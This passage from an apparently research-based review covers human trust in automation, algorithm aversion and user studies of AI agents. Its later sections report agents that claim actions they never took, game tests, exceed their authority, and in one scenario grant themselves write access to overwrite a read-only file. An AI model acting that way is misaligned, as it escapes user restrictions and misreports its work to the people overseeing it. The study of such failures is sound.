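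Distrust lowered the disbelievers' scores. They checked the photographs on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the group of 91, but did not detect threats significantly better. Their joystick scores were worse, and they finished with an average of 963 points against 1,082. They also reported more confidence in their own performance, as Lee and Moray's account would predict. Chung and Yang used seven personal traits to predict which group each person would fall into and were right 70% of the time. Guessing that everyone belonged to the largest group would have been about as accurate, since it contained 91 of the 130 people.

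### Complacency

The experiments described so far mostly show people losing trust in machines that fail. In other experiments, people do not notice the failure. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency, or too little checking of a system that has usually worked, harms performance.

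In one study, 40 participants used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied.

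The groups with constant reliability included people whose automated routine was consistently poor, though this result is often summarised as a danger of highly reliable automation. If their trust had matched the routine's performance, they would have watched it closely. Participants whose routine varied in reliability may have stayed alert because the changes reminded them that it could fail.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system. These participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed. Complacency in the first experiment therefore depended heavily on competing demands on attention. People who delegate a task usually face such demands too, because they delegate it in order to do something else.

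*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports complacency in experts as well as beginners and concludes that simple practice can't overcome it. It also covers a related problem, automation bias, in which people act on an automated aid's wrong advice or overlook something because the aid didn't flag it. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Approval fatigue, where users of coding agents accept permission requests without reading them, may have similar causes.

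Seeing an automated aid fail may do more than a warning to get people to check it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a system using an aid that diagnosed faults. They varied how long participants worked with the aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. Failures changed trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct recommendations did. People may therefore be better off losing some of their trust after a failure, if that makes them start checking again.

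A recent failure doesn't always make people cautious. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a mock fire that Robinette and colleagues (2016) used to test this. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

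All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. That half was only 13 people, so the true refusal rate among people who had seen it perform badly could be as high as one in five. The researchers tested other kinds of failure in further trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. Some followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

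The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure once people were under time pressure. In earlier studies that used computer simulations with no realistic emergency, participants stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. People may also have followed the robot because they doubted their own sense of direction in a smoke-filled hallway. Or they may have guessed the fire was staged and followed the robot because the experiment seemed to require it.

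### Apologies, explanations and promises

Researchers use the term trust repair for anything a machine or its designers do to win back trust after a failure. Most of the experiments involve robots, and they suggest that repair is partly effective and becomes less effective when repeated.

Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six picture puzzles with a robot arm that failed on the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved on without having picked the piece up. In one condition the robot continued without acknowledging the failure. In another it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. In the third it named the error, apologised and, unless it had frozen, corrected the mistake. Participants rated the robot higher in both conditions where it acknowledged the failure than when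 it didn't. They also lost less trust when the robot repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in a new way each time.

The break-even rule makes it reasonable to prefer the robot that admits its errors, because people can fix failures sooner when a machine reports them, and each failure then does less harm. An apology without information about the cause or the damage gives people much less reason to delegate again.

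*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot before and after it apologized for a failure. Average trust was 65.3 at the start, 76.5 after the robot succeeded, 57.0 after it failed and 65.6 after it apologized, so participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost. In a second task they regained 38%. Their opinion of how the robot communicated recovered strongly, but their belief in its competence recovered only in part. The experiment compared each person's trust at successive stages, so it can't show how much trust would have returned without an apology.

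Trust is harder to repair after several failures in a row. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot let people down three times. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore its trustworthiness. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out, as a weakness in this evidence, that trust may not have had time to recover between failures.

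Promising to do better is the riskiest way for a robot to repair trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise raised trust more than an explanation did. But in a study by Nesset and colleagues, a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response. A developer who can't be sure a fault is fixed would do better to explain it.

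Explanations can also work for the wrong reasons. *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed the robot's failure on outside factors. Blaming outside factors is not always the best strategy, since *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites other experiments in which an apology that accepted blame did better than a denial, and a denial sometimes did worse than silence. But Bai and Chen's result, like the soldier-detection studies, suggests that people respond to how an explanation sounds as well as to what they learn from it about future failures.

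Good performance probably matters more than any message. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 69 studies with 7,769 participants, Hancock and colleagues found that a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust in it. If performance does matter more, a run of successes is the most dependable way to repair trust.

### Rare and hidden failures

These experiments tested machines that fail often and visibly. The 70% aid in Yang's experiment failed on 12 of 40 trials, and Chung and Yang's detector was wrong at least 30 times in 100. Even the plant in Lee and Moray's experiment broke down twice in 60 trials. Chung and Yang's participants took about half an hour for 100 trials. At that pace, they would have needed about five hours on average to see one failure by a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks. Experiments of this length can't show what someone does when an agent first fails after a year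 of daily use.

The stakes were also low. Chung and Yang paid participants $20 plus a bonus of at most $10, and missing a threat lost them a few points. Tabatabaei and colleagues deliberately chose failures that couldn't harm anyone. An agent that deletes someone's files might reduce their trust more, and for longer, than the failures in these studies did, or it might just lead them to make backups.

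Hidden failures could reverse the main result. Chung and Yang told participants after every trial whether the detector had been right, but a person who delegates to an agent may never discover some of its mistakes and will count them as successes. In the earlier example from Guo and Yang's model, a person who overweights failures trusts a 90% reliable system as if it were 78% reliable. If they notice only half of the failures, they trust it as if it were 88% reliable. If they notice fewer than about 43%, they trust it more than its reliability warrants, even though they overweight the failures they see. People monitor a system less when they trust it more, so the share of failures they notice may shrink over time.

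Recovery in the laboratory also depends on participants having to stay in the experiment. In Yang's experiments, participants kept receiving the aid's advice after it failed and seeing whether that advice was right. These recovery curves therefore apply mainly to people who keep using a system after it fails.

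## Experiments on choosing between an algorithm and a person

In experiments on algorithm aversion, participants choose between an algorithm's judgement and a human's, usually with money at stake. Those who lose trust in the algorithm after it fails can stop delegating to it altogether. Participants show algorithm aversion if they prefer the human even though the algorithm does better.

### The forecasting experiments

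*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people at a Wharton School laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read a short file on each of a series of real past students, with details such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well the student had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

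- **Control:** participants saw no forecasts.
- **Human:** they made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each.
- **Model:** they saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the right answer.
- **Model and human:** they made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecast and the right answer each time.

Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on all of the next ten students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. In another experiment, participants chose between the model and an earlier participant. Two more experiments used an easier task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

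In all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The largest was the second airline experiment, with 1,036 people recruited online. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of that experiment's data, reports how many participants chose the model in each condition. The original paper reports the confidence ratings, which used a five-point scale.

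| Condition | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 145 of 267 (54%) | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Human | 157 of 261 (60%) | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| Model | 111 of 253 (44%) | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Model and human | 106 of 255 (42%) | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Across all conditions combined, 57% of people who had not seen the model's results chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own results did not detectably change people's choices, although their errors averaged 8.3 ranks, compared with 4.4 for the model.

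Across the five experiments, 83% of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people tended to choose it less often than people who had not seen its results, though in the smaller airline experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

### Why this is under-delegation

The researchers knew that the model's forecasts were more accurate than people's. In the large airline experiment, participants would have earned an average of $0.49 by using the model's forecast and $0.30 by using their own. Those who chose their own forecast gained nothing in return for the lower pay, so their choice was under-delegation.

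Of the people who had not seen the model's results, 43% chose themselves over the model. Seeing the results raised that to 57%, so about three quarters of the under-delegation in the second group would probably have occurred even if people had not seen the model fail.

Participants were also right to lose some confidence in the model. In the first experiment, the control group guessed that its forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. The average payout implies that the real figure was about 18%. People who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%, but they also guessed that their own forecasts would be that accurate 33% of the time, when the real figure was about 14%. Seeing the model's errors corrected much of their overconfidence in the model but little of their overconfidence in themselves. Learning how often a machine fails can therefore lead people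 to a worse decision if they don't also learn how often the alternative fails.

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments, while seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one. The asymmetry is weaker in some of their other data. In the large airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. Both estimates were roughly half as high among people who had seen the relevant results, at 15 for the model and 8 for themselves. Confidence in the model also started higher, which left more room for it to drop.

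Self-confidence affected whether people chose the model. In one experiment, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. They were more confident in their own forecasts than participants paid under stricter rules (3.20 versus 2.67) and less likely to choose the model, although both groups had about the same confidence in the model. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that operators weigh trust in a machine against trust in themselves. It also suggests that people may be especially reluctant to delegate tasks they find easy.

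### A preference for forecasts that might be perfect

Some people reject an algorithm even when they believe it is better. In the large airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect. Among these participants, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Later experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described by Chicago Booth, the business school where both worked, suggest one reason people may choose a person over a more accurate algorithm. People care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 than about the difference between errors of 10 and 12. Suppose a model is always off by 4, while a person is perfect half the time and off by 10 the other half. The model has the smaller average error, 4 against 5. But if people's displeasure grows with the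 square root of the error, their average displeasure is 2 with the model and about 1.6 with the person, so they prefer the person.

In these experiments, participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts as outcomes became less predictable, even though the algorithm always used the best possible strategy. They seemed to value their own chance of a near-perfect forecast more than the algorithm's better average. This preference can't fully explain the 2015 results, because in the airline experiments that asked about both forecasters, participants in every condition thought the model was more likely to be perfect.

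People who prefer near-perfect results could also delegate too much. They might choose an agent that usually does a task flawlessly but occasionally causes a disaster over one that regularly makes small mistakes, even if the first does more harm on average.

### Algorithm appreciation

People don't always start out averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants advice and measured how far they moved towards it. Participants made an estimate, received a suggested answer and then made a final estimate. The measure was

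weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Everyone in an experiment received the same advice for a given question, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. If someone guessed that a man weighed 143 pounds, received advice of 163 and settled on 153, they gave the advice a weight of 50%.

| Task | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
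|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight.

These experiments tested something different from Dietvorst's, though their results look like the reverse of algorithm aversion. Participants never learned whether the advice was right, so they had no failure to react to. They could also follow the advice partway, which is easier than handing over the whole decision. And the experiments compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, while most of Dietvorst's participants chose between a model and themselves.

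Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment. Most people in the control condition of Dietvorst's large airline experiment also chose the model. The two sets of results are compatible because people are often willing to use an algorithm until they see it make mistakes.

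People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment, some participants received advice from one randomly chosen person and others from an algorithm that drew on estimates by 314 people. For the best accuracy, they should have given the single person's advice a weight of about 50% and the algorithm's close to 100%. They gave the person's advice 24% and the algorithm's 34%, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

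Seventy US national security professionals and members of the public made forecasts with the same advice. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

### One piece of bad advice

The forecasting experiments show people a series of imperfect results. Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017) came closer to testing a single salient failure. Participants completed 14 scheduling trials with advice from either a computer system or a person, whom Process Online's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* describes as experienced in managing operating rooms. The advice was bad on the seventh trial.

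Overall, participants didn't use the human's advice more than the computer's, but after the bad advice, their use of the computer's advice fell significantly more than their use of the human's. Because both advisers failed at the same point, this comparison is better evidence of a harsher reaction to machines than one between a model's small errors and a person's large ones. Only seven trials followed the bad advice, so the experiment can't show how long such a reaction would last.

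A later experiment raises doubts about how reliable the effect is. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people through a series of forecasts to see how they recovered from bad advice by an otherwise good adviser. The results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The size of the error may explain some of the disagreement. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), an MIT study that shares its main title with Prahl and Van Swol's paper, reports two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. Participants turned against the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not just when it did worse than they had expected.

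That counts against the idea that people reject machines mainly because they expect perfection, and suggests that they compare a machine with an imagined person. This is sensible if they imagine the person accurately, but Dietvorst's participants overestimated human performance. The control group in the large airline experiment expected to rank 33% of states perfectly, while participants actually managed 4%. People who overestimate human performance that much can reject a good machine while believing that they are judging it fairly.

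### Replications and meta-analyses

Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments comparing responses to AI and to people, and on average they find a small preference for people. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average of d = −0.21, meaning that people responded less favourably to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person responding to a human would be more favourable than one responding to an AI about 56% of the time.

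Responses varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of task and on what the researchers called the system. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI changes quickly and is often a product of how researchers study it. Only 67 of the 440 effects concerned behaviour, and the rest concerned other measures, such as attitudes and intentions. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in customer service and other marketing roles. They conclude that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance.

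Some recent experiments find no aversion to algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct, telling them that the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the humans' answers, even on questions that called for subjective judgement.

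None of these three results contradicts the finding that seeing an algorithm err makes people less likely to use it. They mostly concern people's general response to AI, and Antoniou's participants did not see a chatbot fail before judging its answers. Logg and colleagues point out that later papers often cite the 2015 experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although the experiments tested the effect of seeing errors. Far fewer studies provide evidence for that narrower effect.

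Researchers also use the term "algorithm aversion" in different ways. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave AI advice to members of the US public and people at the West Point military academy. It counted any failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, and found rates of 45.1% among the public and 44.4% at West Point. These high rates of under-reliance don't show a preference for humans, because people routinely discount advice from other people too. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice.

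### When one system's failure counts against others

One accident could reduce delegation to unrelated systems through failure transfer. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies of this transfer, with 3,724 participants. Some studies used real news articles about errors in public services, such as decisions on disability benefits. Participants learned that either an algorithm or a human official had failed, and then judged how likely a different algorithm or official was to fail. They generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one official to another.

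Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to see members of their own group as individuals and members of other groups as alike. On a seven-point scale of how far an agent belonged to their own group, participants rated human officials 5.34 and algorithms 1.86. In one study, the researchers tested this explanation by emphasising the differences between group members, and they report that the results support it.

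It is harder to say whether this much transfer is excessive. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to be alike, since agencies build their own or buy from different contractors. That argument is weaker for AI agents built on the same few models, because their errors overlap. Also, because the studies compared algorithms with officials, they can show that people transfer algorithmic failures more than human ones, but not that people transfer them more than the evidence warrants.

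People who need public services usually can't choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their claim, but they can choose whether to apply. Longoni and colleagues conclude that failure transfer can make people less willing to apply, so under-delegation in this setting could mean giving up a benefit.

Blame and reliance follow different patterns. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people responded less negatively to a brand when an algorithm rather than a person caused harm, and felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Little public anger in a poll after an AI failure therefore doesn't establish that people are still willing to delegate.

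### Letting people adjust the output

The best-known remedy for algorithm aversion is to give people some control over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. In an airline experiment with 1,040 people, the share rose similarly, from 47% to 75–77%.

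In a third experiment, participants were more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. Among those who couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model with an average error of 17.5, so people seem to value having some control more than the improvement they can make with it.

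Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also softened participants' reaction to errors. In the fourth experiment, participants used the model for ten forecasts and then learned how well they had done. Only those who had been unable to change its forecasts became significantly less satisfied with the process. When everyone chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts opted to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

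In that final round, people who made limited adjustments to the model's forecasts had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as people who used the model unchanged (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for people who could adjust freely and 24.5 for people who used only their own forecasts. Participants chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024), Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the adjustment experiment and partly confirmed its result, though they reported problems reproducing it. Letting people choose which algorithm to train also reduced aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. Combining control over the process with control over the output worked no better than either alone.

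Letting people adjust an algorithm's output makes them more willing to rely on it even when they can barely change the output, so it might also increase reliance on a bad algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues tested only models that outperformed their participants. An approval button on an AI agent might similarly reassure users even if they rarely catch a mistake with it.

### Showing that the algorithm learns, and how accurate it is

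People also tend to think that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, participants compared the model with the human on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). The average ratings for learning from mistakes ranged from 3.67 to 3.91. If people believe that a person will improve and a machine won't, they have more reason to treat a machine's error as a sign of how it will perform in the future.

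Reich and colleagues (2023) proposed countering this belief by showing people that the algorithm does learn. Longoni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Berger and colleagues (2021) in which, after bad advice, people's reliance on an algorithm fell more than their reliance on a human, unless the algorithm could learn.

This remedy improves calibration only if the system actually gets better at the task. Dietvorst suggested to Chicago Booth that people might think a machine-learning algorithm is more likely to be near perfect than a fixed one, even if both had identical records. If so, a company could win back trust by describing its product as one that learns, without fixing the fault.

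Accurate information about performance avoids that problem, though it may need to cover both the algorithm and the person. Participants in the 2018 experiments were told the model's average error but not their own likely error, and a majority of those who couldn't adjust the model still chose their own forecasts. In an experiment in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025), guidance that showed the accuracy of both algorithmic and human forecasts could eliminate the effects of feedback on people's choices. The equivalent for AI agents would be to publish their failure rates on a task alongside those of people who do the same task.

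Remedies for algorithm aversion work less well on average than the most famous example suggests. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments, estimates their overall effect size at 0.23. On any common effect-size scale, this is far smaller than the increase from 32% to 76% in the first adjustment experiment.

### From forecasts to actions

Choosing a forecast differs from delegating to an agent in ways that could make people more or less willing to delegate. In the 2015 experiments, participants made their own forecasts even after choosing to use the model's, so delegating saved them no work. Saving work is often the main reason to use an agent, so people may keep delegating to one after a failure that would have made them stop using a forecasting model.

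A bad forecast in these experiments cost a participant at most $1, and the loss did not carry over to the next one. When an agent can do far more damage, the break-even rule may justify abandoning it after one failure, even if it makes fewer mistakes than its user.

The forecasting experiments also mostly offered a choice between using the model and not using it, so they can't show whether a person would keep an agent after a failure but restrict its permissions or check its work more closely.

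A forecasting model only produces forecasts, which may be wrong. An agent can also exceed its authority while completing a task correctly, so better average accuracy would not be enough to decide whether to delegate to it.

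## User studies of AI agents that fail or overstep

Several recent studies asked users of AI agents about failures, including cases where an agent did the job but exceeded its authority. The study by Mittal and colleagues is the most detailed.

### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and left out complaints that an agent wasn't good enough at the work. They listed 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. A language model then labelled all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them.

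| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress (15.4%); costs far more than the task warrants (9.1%) |
| Following the agreed procedure | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%); departs from the plan (11.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Works outside the task (7.5%); takes a serious step without asking (4.2%) |
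| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | (single kind) |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | (single kind: passes a test without doing the job) |

These shares reflect what people post about on Reddit, which is a poor guide to the failures they encounter. The researchers later asked 73 experienced users which kinds of failure they had encountered, and the resulting ranking had almost no correlation (0.03) with the Reddit ranking.

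Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of complaints to 21%, while the share involving wasted resources or bad stopping points rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions and that users responded by handing over larger tasks, which give an agent more chances to waste time and money. If so, some of the improvement led to more delegation instead of fewer failures. But when one category's share falls, the combined share of the others must rise, so the second trend may partly result from the first.

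### Failures people suffered and failures they imagined

The 73 users took part in a survey in July and August 2026. Nearly all delegated tasks to agents often, and 45% worked in software engineering. Each read a description and a short scenario for five of the 23 kinds of failure, then rated on five-point scales how serious each failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. This produced 365 sets of ratings. In 187 cases the user had experienced that kind of failure. In 114 the user hadn't but could imagine it happening, and in 64 the user thought it would never happen in their work.

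Users who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than users who could only imagine it, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. They also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice. The gaps between users who had experienced the failure and those who thought it would never happen to them were even larger, at 0.84 points for severity and 0.98 for willingness to delegate.

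One explanation is that people who have been through a failure know how to deal with it. Another is the description-experience gap, which Mittal and colleagues favour. But in Hertwig's classic experiment on that gap, both groups faced the same gambles, whereas these users judged different failures. Those with experience answered about their own most recent case, while everyone else imagined the failure happening to them, having just read a scenario. In one scenario, an agent departed from its plan and deleted every record in a live database. A user's own latest example of such a departure might have been a skipped test. Both users could judge accurately and still give very different answers. A fairer test would have both groups rate the same incident.

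Users who quit after a failure are also missing from the sample, and it wouldn't take many of them to change the result. Suppose the experienced group's average willingness to delegate again was 4 out of 5 (a figure invented for illustration), and everyone who quit would have answered 1. If 29% of all the people who suffered these failures had quit, the true average would be 4 − 0.29 × 3 = 3.13, and the gap of 0.87 would disappear. The real bias is probably smaller, since someone can stop delegating one kind of task and still use agents often for others.

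The answers also depend on memory. Users rated a past failure after they had repaired the damage and seen how later tasks went. Someone who kept delegating without further trouble may remember the failure as less serious than it seemed at the time.

### Serious failures are harder to notice

Across the 23 kinds of failure, those that users rated as more severe on average also tended to be rated as harder to notice (r = −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing). Failures rated both severe and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking serious steps without asking, and reporting actions that never happened. The two ratings aren't fully separate, because a failure can do more damage when nobody notices it in time to stop it.

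The correlation may partly reflect who rated each kind of failure. Each kind had only 14 to 17 raters, and the share who had experienced it varied widely. Of the 17 people who rated agreement bias, in which an agent gives way to a user who is wrong, 15 had experienced it, compared with only 1 of the 14 who rated exposed information. People without experience of a failure rated it as more severe and less noticeable. By the survey's estimates, this difference in experience alone would make exposed information look about 0.5 points more severe and 0.4 points harder to notice than agreement bias. Average severity varied by at least 2.4 points across the kinds of failure, though, so the mix of raters probably explains only part of the pattern.

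If the pattern is real, users will judge an agent's reliability mostly by its minor failures, such as asking for permission too often.

People were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed security controls. In one scenario, a user told an agent to leave a read-only settings file alone, and the agent gave itself write permission and overwrote it. Users rated this kind of failure 4.24 for severity, and their willingness to delegate similar tasks averaged 2.14, which was 0.90 points lower than for other kinds of failure. Of the 17 raters, 5 had experienced it and the rest imagined it. Imagining a failure lowers willingness by about 0.9 points compared with experiencing it, so the unusually large share of people who imagined this one accounts for about 0.2 points of the difference.

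A strong reaction to an agent getting around a restriction can be reasonable even when the failure does little harm. Users often delegate because they believe that a restriction, such as read-only access, caps the possible loss. Once an agent has got around one, the user must allow for larger losses on every task that relied on that restriction, which lowers the break-even failure rate.

### What users change afterwards

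Mittal and colleagues also asked users what they did after a failure and what they changed, or would change, in the longer term. Users who had experienced the failure most often changed the instructions they gave the agent (36% of the long-term changes they described). Others limited what the agent could do without permission or checked its work by hand. Users tended to restrict permissions after an agent had exceeded its authority, and to check more after it had misreported its work or gamed a test.

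One user stopped an agent that was building something far too elaborate, then threw the work away. After that, the user told agents not to write code until user and agent had agreed on the scope. The user also limited the time and number of attempts, and required approval before an agent could expand a task. Yet the user called the failure "not at all serious" and was extremely likely to delegate again.

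Changing an agent's instructions takes little effort but may not work well. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common kind of failure in the Reddit posts, so an agent that has already overstepped may also ignore the new rule. A limit on its permissions is harder to break. Users who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose such limits, while those who had experienced one leaned towards instructions and checking. Mittal and colleagues see the experienced users as more pragmatic. These users might also have settled for weaker protection because tighter permissions would slow them down.

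Checking also has limits. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which business users often missed critical flaws in AI-written data analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. Tiring supervision may lead developers to approve such code, but the survey can't establish this, since developers who don't understand the code may find it more tiring to supervise.

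The same developers described what would lead them to give agents more autonomy. In two thirds of the answers, they asked for more reliable work, and in 59% they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible (an answer could count towards both). One developer wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action". Developers like this one would delegate more to agents with tighter permissions, because they could safely stop watching each step.

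### Regret over unauthorised actions

The study by Pochampally and colleagues shows that an agent can lose users' trust without making a mistake. In the study, 20 students used the agent OpenClaw for five tasks, always in the same order, and rated each on five-point scales.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
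| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers call the students' reaction to the email "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent took an action the user would not have authorised, even if it did the job well. They distinguish it from the confusion that earlier researchers found in airline pilots when cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected. The students understood what OpenClaw had done but objected that it had not checked with them.

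The objection is complicated because the task was to send the email. One student admitted having told the agent to send it but still thought there "should exist a guardrail" so that a person could review it first. The agent had followed the instruction literally, but the student did not consider that instruction final approval of a message nobody had read.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lack of trust may reflect a weaker result, but this is unlikely to explain the demand for approval. In written comments, 18 of the 20 students said they had wanted a preview. Eight also said they were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, although a new file does little harm and is easy to delete.

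The loss of trust didn't carry over to the next task, comparing internship offers. Trust was 3.95, slightly higher than before the email, and the wish for the agent to ask first had dropped to 2.50. At the end, no student was unwilling to use the agent, though nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. The study had no comparison group that skipped the email, so trust might have risen further without it. The stakes were also limited because the documents were invented and the email went to a test account.

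Users who want to preview an email before an agent sends it aren't delegating too little. Reading a short email takes seconds, and an embarrassing message to a professor can't be taken back, so the check is well worth the time. Agents may also lose trust by acting too soon when only the user can say what a good result is. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people trying out commercial agents, one participant complained that the agent had never asked about their preferences.

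However, what people say about risky actions may not match what they delegate. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) logged how 73 students carried out 16 tasks on a website built for the experiment. Fifty of them could do each task by hand or ask an AI assistant to do it. These students did not seem to keep deletions for themselves, even though deletions are irreversible. They sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task for deleting records, the same as for reading them, and 0.25 for updating them. The differences between types of task could have been due to chance.

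Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Even telling 25 of them to rely on it as much as possible raised its use only modestly. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because a count of messages can't show whether students took more care with deletions. The site also showed students the result of each action, and they had none of their own data to lose. The two studies are still compatible, since people may want an agent to ask before an irreversible step and yet delegate that step when it doesn't ask.

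### Errors that carry over to the next task

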